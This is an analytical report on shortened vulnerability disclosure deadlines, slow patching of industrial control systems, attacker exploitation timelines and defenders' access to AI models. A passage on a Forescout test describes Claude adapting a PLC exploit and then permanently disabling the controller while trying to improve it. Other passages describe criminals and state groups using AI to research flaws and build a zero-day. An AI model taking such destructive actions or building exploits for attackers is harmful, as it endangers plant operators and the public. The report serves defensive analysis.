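A finder who sets a deadline for publishing a flaw puts pressure on its developers to fix it. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*.

| | Earlier policy | From January 2027 |
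|---|---|---|
| Publication of high and critical flaws | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Call to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress to ask for 14 more days. The new deadlines don't cover unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner.

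Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, had announced a slower change three days earlier. The team now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and will cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch.

Both organisations argue that flaws no longer stay secret for long. If one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too, and an attacker may be using that other model. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, though its announcement gives no rate. Others had already patched 18 of the flaws Anthropic reported, which shows that rediscovery happens, but that is a small number among thousands of reports. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find a flaw within the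 extra 60 days that a longer deadline would allow. Otherwise, publication gives attackers information they would not have had.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch and whether less serious flaws should get longer deadlines. Silvanovich sees little point in waiting after a patch, because attackers can work out the flaw from the changed code almost at once. Anthropic waits 30 days before giving full details, so that users have time to install the fix. Silvanovich also argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so every flaw gets the same deadline. Anthropic gives less serious flaws 15 more days, which could lead to arguments over ratings. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says it will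 usually accept the maintainer's rating.

Software vendors gave Project Zero several reasons not to cut its deadline all at once. They warned that attackers could exploit flaws published before vendors had improved their repair process. Vendors might also fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they thought they couldn't meet. Silvanovich's gradual timetable is meant to avoid these problems. Anthropic is moving faster, even though many maintainers couldn't meet its old deadline. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic has held some serious reports unpublished for more than 90 days. It has given the maintainers concerned 30 more days.

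The change could leave a plant that patches slowly exposed for longer. In the invented timetable for the pumping station, the finder reports the flaw on day 10, the maintainers release a fix on day 30, and the station installs it on day 180. Under the old policy, Anthropic would publish full details on day 75, and the station would be exposed for 105 days to anyone who read them. Under the new policy, it would publish on day 60, and the exposure would last 120 days. The shorter deadline wouldn't make the fix arrive sooner, because these maintainers needed only 20 days to release it.

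If the flaw was serious and the maintainers never replied, it would become public on day 40 instead of day 100, with no fix available. That would help an attacker who didn't already know about it, but the utility could also disconnect the controller from the internet two months sooner, if someone realised the controller contained the faulty library. Silvanovich urges vendors to prepare protections of this kind, because attackers may find a flaw first whatever the deadline.

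Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, naming critical infrastructure as an example, and will agree on a timetable with the vendor. This should work when Anthropic reports a flaw directly to a controller maker. It is less likely to help when the flaw is in a general-purpose library, because Anthropic then deals with the library's maintainers, who may not know that any plant uses their code.

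## How long a fix takes to reach a working plant

Few public records trace a flaw from an open-source maintainer towards a working plant. Two of the best come from Abhinav Agarwal, an engineer at Rubrik, who found nine flaws in two open-source libraries in spring 2026 and later published the dates of each step. One library is used in electrical substations and the other in hospitals.

### Two libraries

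Substation equipment uses the libIEC61850 library to exchange control and protection messages. Agarwal (2026, *libIEC61850*) didn't know the library's code but found flaws in it within a week using AI-assisted review, and reported four of them on 7 May. All four were fixed the next day on a public development branch, a working copy of the code that anyone can read. Vendors usually wait for a numbered release before they update their products, and MZ Automation, the library's developer, didn't publish one until 23 July, 76 days after the fixes.

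Hospital imaging systems use the other library, DCMTK, to store and exchange scans. Agarwal found five flaws in it using ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, then confirmed them by hand, according to HIPAA Journal (2026). *OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the maintainers began fixing the flaws within a day. They finished in under three weeks, but had not published a numbered release with the fixes when CISA issued its warning, or later when Agarwal wrote up the two cases together.

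| Step (all dates 2026) | libIEC61850 | DCMTK |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the maintainers | 7 May | 11 May |
| First fix in public code | 8 May | 12 May |
| Last of the reported flaws fixed | 8 May | 29 May |
| CISA advisory | 23 July | 30 June |
| Numbered release | 23 July | None by the time of the advisory |
| First fix to advisory | 76 days | 49 days |

Official records support the later dates. A notice from CISA (2026) lists seven advisories released on 23 July, including ICSA-26-204-06 on libIEC61850. The CVE Program's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow in MZ Automation libIEC61850* (2026), which CISA filed for one of the four flaws, has the same publication date and credits Agarwal. A day later, CISA marked the flaw as having no known exploitation. For DCMTK, the CVE Program's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit Missing Release of Memory after Effective Lifetime* (2026) directs users to a snapshot of the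 latest code and recommends the next release "once it becomes available". The dates of the reports and first fixes come from Agarwal alone, but Agarwal identifies each code change, so anyone can check them against the projects' public histories.

Nobody has fully explained the 76 days between the fixes and publication. CISA reserved catalogue numbers for the libIEC61850 flaws on 9 June, 32 days after the fixes, and publication took another 44 days. MZ Automation may have wanted to put several fixes into one release. Version 1.6.2 also fixed a flaw reported by a researcher at the Central Power Research Institute, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63550*, and Agarwal mentions other security fixes that apparently have no CVE. Bundling fixes spares vendors and plants several rounds of testing, but it delays the fixes that are finished first.

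Attackers could read the fixes throughout those weeks, so Agarwal proposes an interim warning whenever a fix must be published before a release is ready. The warning would name the affected component and versions and describe the repair's progress. CISA sometimes warns early. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) describes an advisory on lib60870, another MZ Automation library, that recommended a version not yet available. An early warning also alerts attackers, but it tells them less if they can already read the fix.

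Agarwal's timetable also gave plants little time. On 3 July, Agarwal told CISA and MZ Automation that code demonstrating the flaws would follow the advisory, and published the code on 23 July, the day of the release. Attackers therefore had a working demonstration on the same day that product vendors could begin work on their updates. The disclosure policy that Anthropic will adopt in January 2027 would normally have delayed full technical details by another 30 days.

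The DCMTK fixes reached some users quickly. By 7 July, a week after the advisory, Debian (2026), a volunteer project that distributes Linux and thousands of other open-source programs, had adapted the fixes to the older DCMTK version it supplies. Debian can do this because it builds its packages from source, but a hospital that bought a finished imaging system usually can't make such changes itself.

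### From the library to the plant

Once a fixed version of the library is out, a vendor with a complete software bill of materials can quickly find which of its products are affected, if someone there is watching the library for security fixes. Agarwal wants buyers to require both the bill of materials and this monitoring in their contracts, along with a statement for each product on whether a given advisory applies. A large utility could insist on such terms, but a town that buys two pumps a decade has much less influence over a manufacturer.

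Small errors in public notices can mislead the people doing this search. CISA's catalogue entry lists DCMTK 3.7.0 as affected, but a HIPAA Journal article says the flaws affect versions before 3.7.0. A hospital that relied on the article could wrongly conclude that version 3.7.0 was safe.

If the vendor has changed the library's code for its product, it may have to adapt the upstream fix before using it. Once the product is rebuilt, the vendor may also need to repeat conformance tests, which check that devices still exchange messages as the standard requires. These tests matter because substation equipment from different makers has to work together. Equipment that protects people or machinery may need a new safety assessment as well.

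The operator then runs its own tests, because the vendor can't reproduce every plant's combination of equipment and settings. Siemens, which makes substation equipment, strongly recommends that operators validate each security update before installing it and have trained staff supervise the installation on site. For a utility with dozens of unstaffed substations, this can mean sending an engineer to each one.

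Dean Parsons of SANS, a security training institute, says plants must weigh the risks of installing an update now against those of waiting for planned maintenance. Updating now could mean downtime, a failed installation and rearranged maintenance, while waiting leaves the chance that an attacker reaches the control network, obtains an exploit and uses it. Parsons suggests in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* that plants may be able to patch supervisory computers sooner than controllers if operators can run the process from screens mounted on the equipment.

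Many plants don't patch routinely. In a recent SANS survey that Parsons cites, 34% of respondents applied vendor-approved patches on a schedule tested in advance. In 2023, according to SANS, fewer than 30% did so, and only 15% patched during routine maintenance. The improvement is small and could reflect differences in who answered each survey.

Some of the delay has little to do with machinery. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) analysed 132 patching tasks that ran late between October 2016 and May 2021 in eight teams at two healthcare organisations, and traced the delays to people and organisation as well as technology. Two organisations can't represent a whole sector, and hospitals differ from power plants, but an update that needs several teams to agree on a date will probably run into similar problems in both.

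### Measured delays

The best measurements of OT patching cover devices visible from the internet. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 100,000 of these devices and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure.

In the same period, vendors took an average of 150 days to patch flaws in the software that runs operators' screens, according to a study of 2015 and 2016 data by Trend Micro and its Zero Day Initiative that SecurityWeek covered. If the two samples are comparable, most devices stayed unpatched for at least seven months after someone reported a flaw. The 180 days before the fix arrives in the invented pumping station timetable would then be slightly optimistic. Both sets of figures are about a decade old, though, so they don't show how fast vendors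 and plants work now.

A more recent survey, *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025), used an internet scanning service to find nearly 70,000 exposed OT devices. About 1,200 of these were Rockwell controllers with a serious flaw disclosed more than seven years earlier. Nearly 200 had not received a 2021 patch for another flaw, and Rockwell still offered the faulty version for download, apparently without a warning. About half of the exposed controllers of one widely used Siemens model were unpatched.

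These are counts at one moment, so they show that some owners wait for years but not how long a typical owner waits. Some of the devices may also be honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The largest uncertainty is about plants that don't appear in the scans. Operators who keep their controllers off the internet may patch them sooner because their plants are better run, or later because they feel safer.

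Office software gets fixed much faster than OT, according to the people responsible for it. *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026) reports a survey of more than 900 security staff, 83% of whom said they fixed serious flaws in working applications within a week. Respondents may exaggerate their speed, but the difference from OT is too large for exaggeration alone to explain.

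Operators often have no patch to install. Dragos (2026) found that 26% of the industrial advisories it examined for 2025 contained neither a patch nor a mitigation (another way to reduce the risk). Dragos' *Launched* (2026) puts the figure at 25%. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* describes the 26% as advisories without a patch, but this probably understates the share without one, because Dragos' count excludes advisories that offer only a mitigation, such as a firewall rule.

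Vendors can also delay the public warning. Dragos told vendors about flaws it had seen attackers use, and in several cases waited more than 90 days for a public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. In Agarwal's cases, a researcher found the flaw and nobody had reported an attack, so there was less time pressure. Dragos has a reason to stress gaps in vendors' advice because it sells customers the missing advice, but those customers would soon notice if it invented any gaps.

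According to SecureWorld, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit was 24 days in 2025. A plant that patches once a year would be exposed to such an exploit for most of the year, unless it had blocked access to the vulnerable device.

### What the rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard CIP-007 requires grid operators to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within 35 days of completing a check, they must install each patch that applies to their systems or write a dated plan to reduce the risk until they do. If a vendor releases a patch just after a check, the operator may have up to 70 days to install it or write a plan.

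The plan must include a timeframe, but the standard sets no maximum, and a senior manager can approve an extension. In the pumping station's timetable, the vendor's update is ready on day 90 and the utility installs it on day 180. A grid operator could legally follow the same timetable if it had a plan in place by day 160. Under this rule, operators can't ignore a patch, but they can wait until it is safe to install it.

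CIP-007 has little effect on the earlier delays. Operators check the sources they have chosen to track, which are usually the makers of their equipment. For a utility that tracks only the maker of its protective relays, the rule's time limit would have started when the relay maker released its own update, not with the libIEC61850 fixes of 8 May or the release of 23 July. The rule also applies only to systems with a high or medium impact on the main transmission grid, which leaves out many small sites, most local distribution and all water utilities.

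Plants elsewhere often rely on IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial security. One part, IEC 62443-2-3, gives guidance on keeping an inventory and on testing and scheduling patches. It also provides a common format for vendors to tell customers which patches they have approved. Huff and colleagues note that plants use the standards to justify their decisions on scheduling, testing and separating equipment. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding, and it doesn't set the same deadline for every plant.

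The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of digital products, not the plants that use them. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers from 11 September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

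The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to list the components in their products, repair flaws without delay and provide security updates, normally free of charge. The support period must reflect how long customers are likely to use the product and be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

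These duties address the step at which fixes like those for libIEC61850 can get lost. A relay maker that has to list its components should find out sooner that it uses a faulty library. "Without delay" sets no fixed deadline, so much will depend on how regulators interpret it. The repair duties won't cover most equipment now in plants, because they apply to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty does cover older products.

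The Act doesn't require plants to install updates. It calls for automatic updates where appropriate, but its preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. A controller maker could therefore comply fully, providing prompt and free updates, while its customers kept running the old version.

### Hurried patches and the November outages

A series of outages in mid-November 2026 drew wider attention to the danger of a bad update and prompted questions about whether organisations were now patching too fast. The outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

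The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

Jeremie Harris, a commentator who runs Gladstone AI, said in an interview that hurried patches can conflict with other systems and that failures at the FAA and JPMorgan might fit this pattern. EconoTimes' *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Discovery as Attack Attribution Remains Difficult* notes that Harris didn't establish that patching caused either failure.

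One confirmed case shows that hurried patches can fail, but not how often, because nobody has counted the ones that worked. The case is also a poor guide to how a pumping station's programmable logic controller would behave. Controllers run simpler software than a large agency's network, so an update has fewer other programs to disturb. But a small utility may have no spare controller to test the update on, and a failure stops a physical process.

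How quickly a plant should install a patch depends on how likely an attack on that plant is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hurried patch has a 1 in 50 chance of stopping the pump for a day, and that waiting two months for planned maintenance reduces this to almost nothing. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker uses the flaw during those two months, and an attack would do ten times as much damage as a failed patch, waiting is still better, because its expected loss is a hundredth of a day's outage, compared with a fiftieth from hurrying. If attackers are already using the flaw and the controller is on the internet, the chance might be 1 in 20, and the expected loss from waiting would be 25 times the loss from hurrying.

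A failed patch is easier to handle than an attack. Engineers choose when to install a patch, watch the equipment and keep the old version ready to restore, whereas an attacker may strike on a freezing night and falsify the readings. This is a reason to patch quickly when an attack is likely, provided that staff are there to run the equipment by hand.

Slow patching is linked to more breaches in ordinary IT as well. In the survey that Alger reports, 97% of organisations that took four to seven days to fix serious flaws had suffered a breach through a known flaw, compared with 77% of those that took less than a day. The faster organisations may also have been better at security in other ways, so speed may not account for the whole difference. A rate of 77% is still high, which suggests that quick patching alone doesn't keep intruders out.

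### Delays that AI could shorten

AI has already removed most of the delay at the start of Agarwal's libIEC61850 timeline. Finding the flaws took up to a week and fixing them took a day, which is at most 8 of the 84 days before the numbered release. Eliminating both steps would bring the release forward by only about a tenth, so any larger gain has to come from the later steps.

The wait for a release looks like the easiest delay to shorten, since the libIEC61850 fixes already existed and Debian adapted the DCMTK fixes within a week of the advisory. AI tools could draft the advisory, adapt a fix to older versions and run the project's tests. But Debian worked that quickly without any announced breakthrough in tools, and the two libraries' developers had written their fixes quickly too. The remaining time went on coordination, or on decisions about when to publish, which a faster tool doesn't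 make.

Compiling component inventories is a more promising use of AI. A language model can read disorganised purchase records, manuals and old project files, and could compare their contents with new advisories. Vendors' advisories are hard for older tools to process. Huff and colleagues found that 74% of the advisories for flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities were ordinary web pages, and about 12% used the main machine-readable format.

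In a small example of such work from the same study, Huff and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the catalogue's entries by product type, using each flaw's name and description. The model put only two entries under industrial control software, but the team estimated that about 65% of the catalogue could plausibly affect OT environments, because plants also run Windows, web browsers and firewalls. Sorting flaws by product type is therefore only a start, because the plant still has to know what it owns, and a model can't list a controller that appears in no document and that no monitoring tool has detected.

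AI can write extra regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, and help engineers choose which to run first. Public evidence of how well this works for industrial products is lacking. A controller maker could supply it by reporting how many days AI saved between an upstream fix and the maker's own approved update, and how many faulty updates still reached customers.

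Researchers have tried to avoid the wait for a shutdown. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a prototype that repairs a controller's program while it is running. In most of the tests it located the flaw in under a minute, and the repair slowed the program by millionths of a second. One test used a controller connected to a simulated desalination plant. The prototype uses conventional program analysis, not AI. It repairs the control program that engineers load onto the device, so it wouldn't replace a faulty library in the manufacturer's firmware. Operators would also need great confidence in a repair before making it while the plant is running.

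Better prioritising could help without making any single step faster. Dragos judged that only 2% or 3% of the industrial flaws it assessed for 2025 needed immediate action (its two summaries differ). About 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protections, and 27% weren't worth fixing. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) found confirmed use by attackers for 29 of 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, or 1.3%. Attackers may have used others without anyone noticing, and EmberOT, like Dragos, sells OT security products.

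If these proportions are roughly right, a plant with two shutdowns a year could deal with most of its risk with a few well-chosen patches. Choosing them is getting harder, since CISA published 508 industrial advisories in 2025, 20% more than the year before. An AI tool could read them all, but it would start from unreliable information. Dragos found that a quarter of the severity scores for industrial flaws were wrong, and the CISA entry for libIEC61850 names one type of memory error in its title and another in its description.

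A low rate of past exploitation may also be a poor basis for ranking flaws if AI makes exploits easier to write, because attackers could then use flaws that were previously not worth the effort. A plant would have to revise its ranking as attackers' habits changed, and some of the flaws at the top would have no patch from the vendor.

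## How fast attackers exploit flaws and how long defenders keep the better tools

A plant that needs six months to install a fix is in danger only if an attacker has a working exploit sooner. It is harder to measure how fast attackers work than how fast plants install fixes, because attackers don't report when they finish an exploit. AI may be making attackers faster, although AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use the strongest models first.

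### From publication to exploitation

Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018, according to a Google measure cited in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), of Google's incident response business Mandiant, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that the average for 2025 was minus seven days. Kutscher takes this to mean that attackers now routinely start exploiting flaws before a patch is out.

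The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 10, 20 and 30 days after the patches came out, and a fourth 88 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, although the patch came first in three of the four cases.

VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw's CVE appears and reports the median, which a few extreme cases can't distort. In the table, the 2025 total of 884 comes from *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), and the other figures from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

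| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws newly known to be exploited | 884 | 495 |
| Share exploited on or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, per half-year | 194 | about 200 |

According to Garrity, the share exploited by the day of publication was already about 24% in 2024, so the 2025 figure looks more like a temporary peak than part of a steady rise. The number exploited within a month has barely changed. The median fell by a third because more of the exploited flaws were a few months old and fewer were very old. Attackers may have become faster, but they also had more new flaws to choose from, since published CVEs rose 45% from one half-year to the next.

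Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reported a sharper increase during 2025. It counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers had exploited, up from 71 the year before. VulnCheck's total also includes old and less severe flaws, so both trends can be right.

A fall from 120 days to 80 would more than double the exposure window for the pumping station in the earlier example. The library's maintainers publish the flaw on day 30, and the station installs the fix 150 days later, on day 180. The window is 30 days if an exploit appears 120 days after publication and 70 days if it appears after 80. For a flaw that attackers exploit before publication, the window is at least 150 days.

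Attackers can learn of a flaw from its fix before the official warning appears, as probably happened in the 2025 Ivanti case. VulnCheck's method would count such a flaw as exploited before publication, even though customers could already have installed the fix. The 23% therefore probably includes some flaws that weren't zero-days.

### What the figures leave out

All of these times, including the median of 80 days, cover only flaws that attackers were caught using. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Attackers may never use most of the other flaws.

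Investigators also miss some exploitation. Kutscher describes spies who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days in network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so if investigators arrive at the end of a 400-day intrusion, any logs of how the attackers got in are gone. If investigators never identify the flaw, the intrusion isn't counted as exploitation. If they find only later uses of the flaw, they date the first use too late, which makes attackers look slower than they were.

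The data also depend on where people look. Garrity lists 79 organisations and researchers that were first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. A third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, which anyone on the internet can attack and several security firms monitor closely. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as decoys and saw attackers exploit 61 flaws on them, only 12 of which CISA had listed in its catalogue. Far fewer observers can see inside a plant's control network, so the true delay for controllers could be shorter or longer than 80 days.

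Kutscher reports that exploits of software flaws began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, more than any other method. Kutscher doesn't attribute that year's breaches to AI and thinks most of the successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures, but these breaches happened before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### Exploitation of flaws that AI found

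If AI tools are finding dangerous flaws, attackers should want to use some of them. By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with finding 442 CVEs and knew of two that attackers had exploited, or 0.45%. Garrity's broader count of 1,061 AI-found flaws included 14 that attackers were known to have exploited, or 1.3%. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of Anthropic's 442.

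The flaws may have mattered little, since attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them, and the 1.3% is close to the overall rate. An intruder who already has a reliable way into one company's firewalls gains little from a second. But Google reported that flaws found by AI let an attacker run code on the victim's machine more often than other flaws do. Many of them would be useful to some attacker, even if few are easy to exploit widely.

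The fixes may also have come in time. Developers usually publish a CVE when they release the fix, so most of the 442 flaws probably had a fix by the time attackers could read about them. This explanation is convincing for Firefox, which updates itself on most computers, but less so for a library inside a product that customers rarely update, because the flaw stays open there long after the announcement. For half of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, the first known exploitation came at least 80 days after publication, so attackers do go after users who patch late.

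Third, exploitation may have gone unnoticed or not started yet. Garrity could attribute only 126 CVEs to Anthropic in July, so by November many of the 442 had been public for less than four months. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication. The count also omits most flaws that Anthropic has reported but developers haven't fixed, because these usually have no CVE yet. An attacker who found one of them independently would have a zero-day.

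The low count is good evidence that AI-found flaws haven't caused a wave of attacks so far. We can't tell from it whether attacks were rare because the flaws were unimportant or because they were fixed quickly, and the reason probably differs between products. The count is least reliable for predicting attacks on plants, which may run the same software for another decade. In 2021, Rockwell disclosed the controller flaw discussed earlier, and attacks using it came to light only in 2026.

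Garrity concludes that the effect of AI-assisted discovery has been "real but modest" and expects advanced models to help defenders more than attackers. The totals support the first conclusion, since CVEs rose 45% from one half-year to the next while flaws newly known to be exploited rose only 10%. This suggests that a lack of time, skill or interest limits attackers more than a shortage of flaws does. AI could still change that by making exploits easier to write.

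### A test on a real controller

In September 2026, Forescout published a test of how much AI helps attackers exploit industrial controllers. Its researchers had already written a working exploit for one PLC model. They asked Claude to adapt it to a related model from the same manufacturer, using a flaw that had been public since 2021.

Claude built the exploit, but only with a lot of help. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, the work took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model fees. In an earlier attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could crash the controller but not take control of it, so the researchers switched to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. They also had to tell Claude what to focus on and steer it away from false leads. Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude had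 not built the exploit "entirely autonomously".

Once it had a working exploit, Claude produced two usable versions in 12 minutes. It then tried to improve them and permanently disabled the controller (Paganini, 2026, *$536 and 8 Hours*).

Accidentally ruining a controller would set back an attacker who wanted to control a process secretly, and it would be expensive for anyone with only one controller to practise on. But an attacker who only wanted to stop a pump would have succeeded. The accident might even be worse for the utility than a deliberate shutdown, because workers would have to replace the controller instead of restarting it. An attacker who relies on AI may therefore cause more damage than intended.

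Forescout concluded that "substantial barriers remain". TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes such attacks as impractical for criminals, because the researchers had to contribute so much, but still a concern when states are behind them. The $536 fee would deter few attackers. The researchers' knowledge of the controller is harder to obtain, but a state can hire experts or train them.

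The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers knew that the first controller was vulnerable, had a working exploit for it and kept the second one on a bench. Claude didn't have to discover a new flaw, get into a plant's network or work out what the controller was doing there. We also can't tell from the eight-hour result how much time the AI saved, because an expert who already had one exploit might have adapted it fairly quickly without AI.

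In other ways, the test may understate the danger. Opus 4.6 was at least six months old by September, and Anthropic already had much stronger models. Forescout expects the required cost and expertise to fall as models improve. Manufacturers often reuse code across a product line, so if adapting an exploit takes a day instead of weeks, one working exploit can soon threaten owners of several products. Each owner would still have to wait for the update to their own product.

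### Interest from states and criminals

Groups linked to governments are already using AI to look for flaws in embedded software, which runs the small computers inside other equipment. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group linked to China that used Google's Gemini model to research such devices, including router software and a file-transfer protocol common in the car industry. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests about known flaws and exploits, and Google thinks this has given the group a larger stock of working exploits.

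Google doesn't report that the Chinese group found a usable flaw, and the targets Google names aren't PLCs. Routers still matter to plants, because attackers may have used router flaws to get into the networks in Lviv and Poland. Google can see how people use Gemini, but it sees much less of groups that use other companies' models or run a model on their own computers, so its examples probably cover only part of the activity.

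The same report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations through a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google told the tool's developer and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The exploit bypassed a second login check, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

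This happened within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement. Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model, though probably not Gemini. So attackers could already develop some zero-day exploits with AI while the best models were restricted. Attacks on control systems have been less successful. AI-assisted intruders failed to get into those in Monterrey (Small Wars Journal, 2026), and the Siemens campaign had no reported physical effect.

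### How defenders got access

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders what Anthropic later called "a window of time" to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The table shows how access changed during 2026.

| Date | Change | Weeks since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations, some in power and water | 8 |
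| Week of 8 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners | 9 |
| By 13 June | Anthropic disables both models after a US government order | 10 |
| 1 July | Anthropic starts restoring access | 12 |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 | 19 |
| 8 October | Anthropic starts a programme for operational technology | 26 |

The first partners in Anthropic's Mythos rollout were mainly large technology companies and security firms, according to Capacity (2026). Suppliers of operational technology complained in meetings that Anthropic had left them out, four people told Nextgov/FCW (*Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*, 2026). One of the four said that American Water, a large US utility, had discussed Mythos with the White House's cyber office.

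The complaint was reasonable, but early access would have helped some of these companies more than others. A controller maker can search and repair its own source code, but a utility usually has neither the code nor the right to change it, so it may have to wait for its suppliers to fix any new flaws it learns about. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies also need to decide where to start once they have the model. Giving the first group access was also of some use to plants, since many of them use network equipment and firewalls made by Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

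Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the June group of partners includes industries mostly missing from the first, such as power, water and healthcare. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on.

In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, and that it had not developed them and knew of no other company that had. Less than two weeks later, it released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5 blocked cybersecurity work that could serve attack as well as defence. They made a wide release safer, but they can also stop an honest engineer from checking whether a flaw is real.

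The August change was meant to reduce that drawback. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't instruct the model directly, so they would have difficulty making it write an exploit. The arrangement suits a controller maker with its own source code better than a utility that has only the finished device.

The withdrawal in June shows that defenders can lose access too. The US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, and the company shut both models off for every customer to ensure compliance (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government let Anthropic partly restore access to Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the remaining restrictions (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).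 Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

A gap of less than three weeks is short compared with the time a plant takes to install a fix. The risk of losing access is greater for defenders outside the United States, because the order was aimed at foreigners and the June partners came from more than 15 countries. A European controller maker that builds its testing around an American model could lose access to it overnight, while attackers using other tools continue.

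The October programme was the first that Anthropic designed around operational technology. It gives models, engineers and threat research to 11 consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already rely on. Anthropic will begin with a small group of providers to learn what works, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

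Anthropic didn't say who would pay for the computing. A bigger gap, according to Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, is that nobody has explained how the partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. More access to AI models doesn't give a plant more maintenance shutdowns in which to install those fixes.

### Comparing the lead with the time plants need

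Defenders keep their lead until attackers can use a model that is about as capable as Mythos Preview and lacks effective safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models this capable within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the lead would end between December 2026 and June 2027, about eight to 14 months after Glasswing began.

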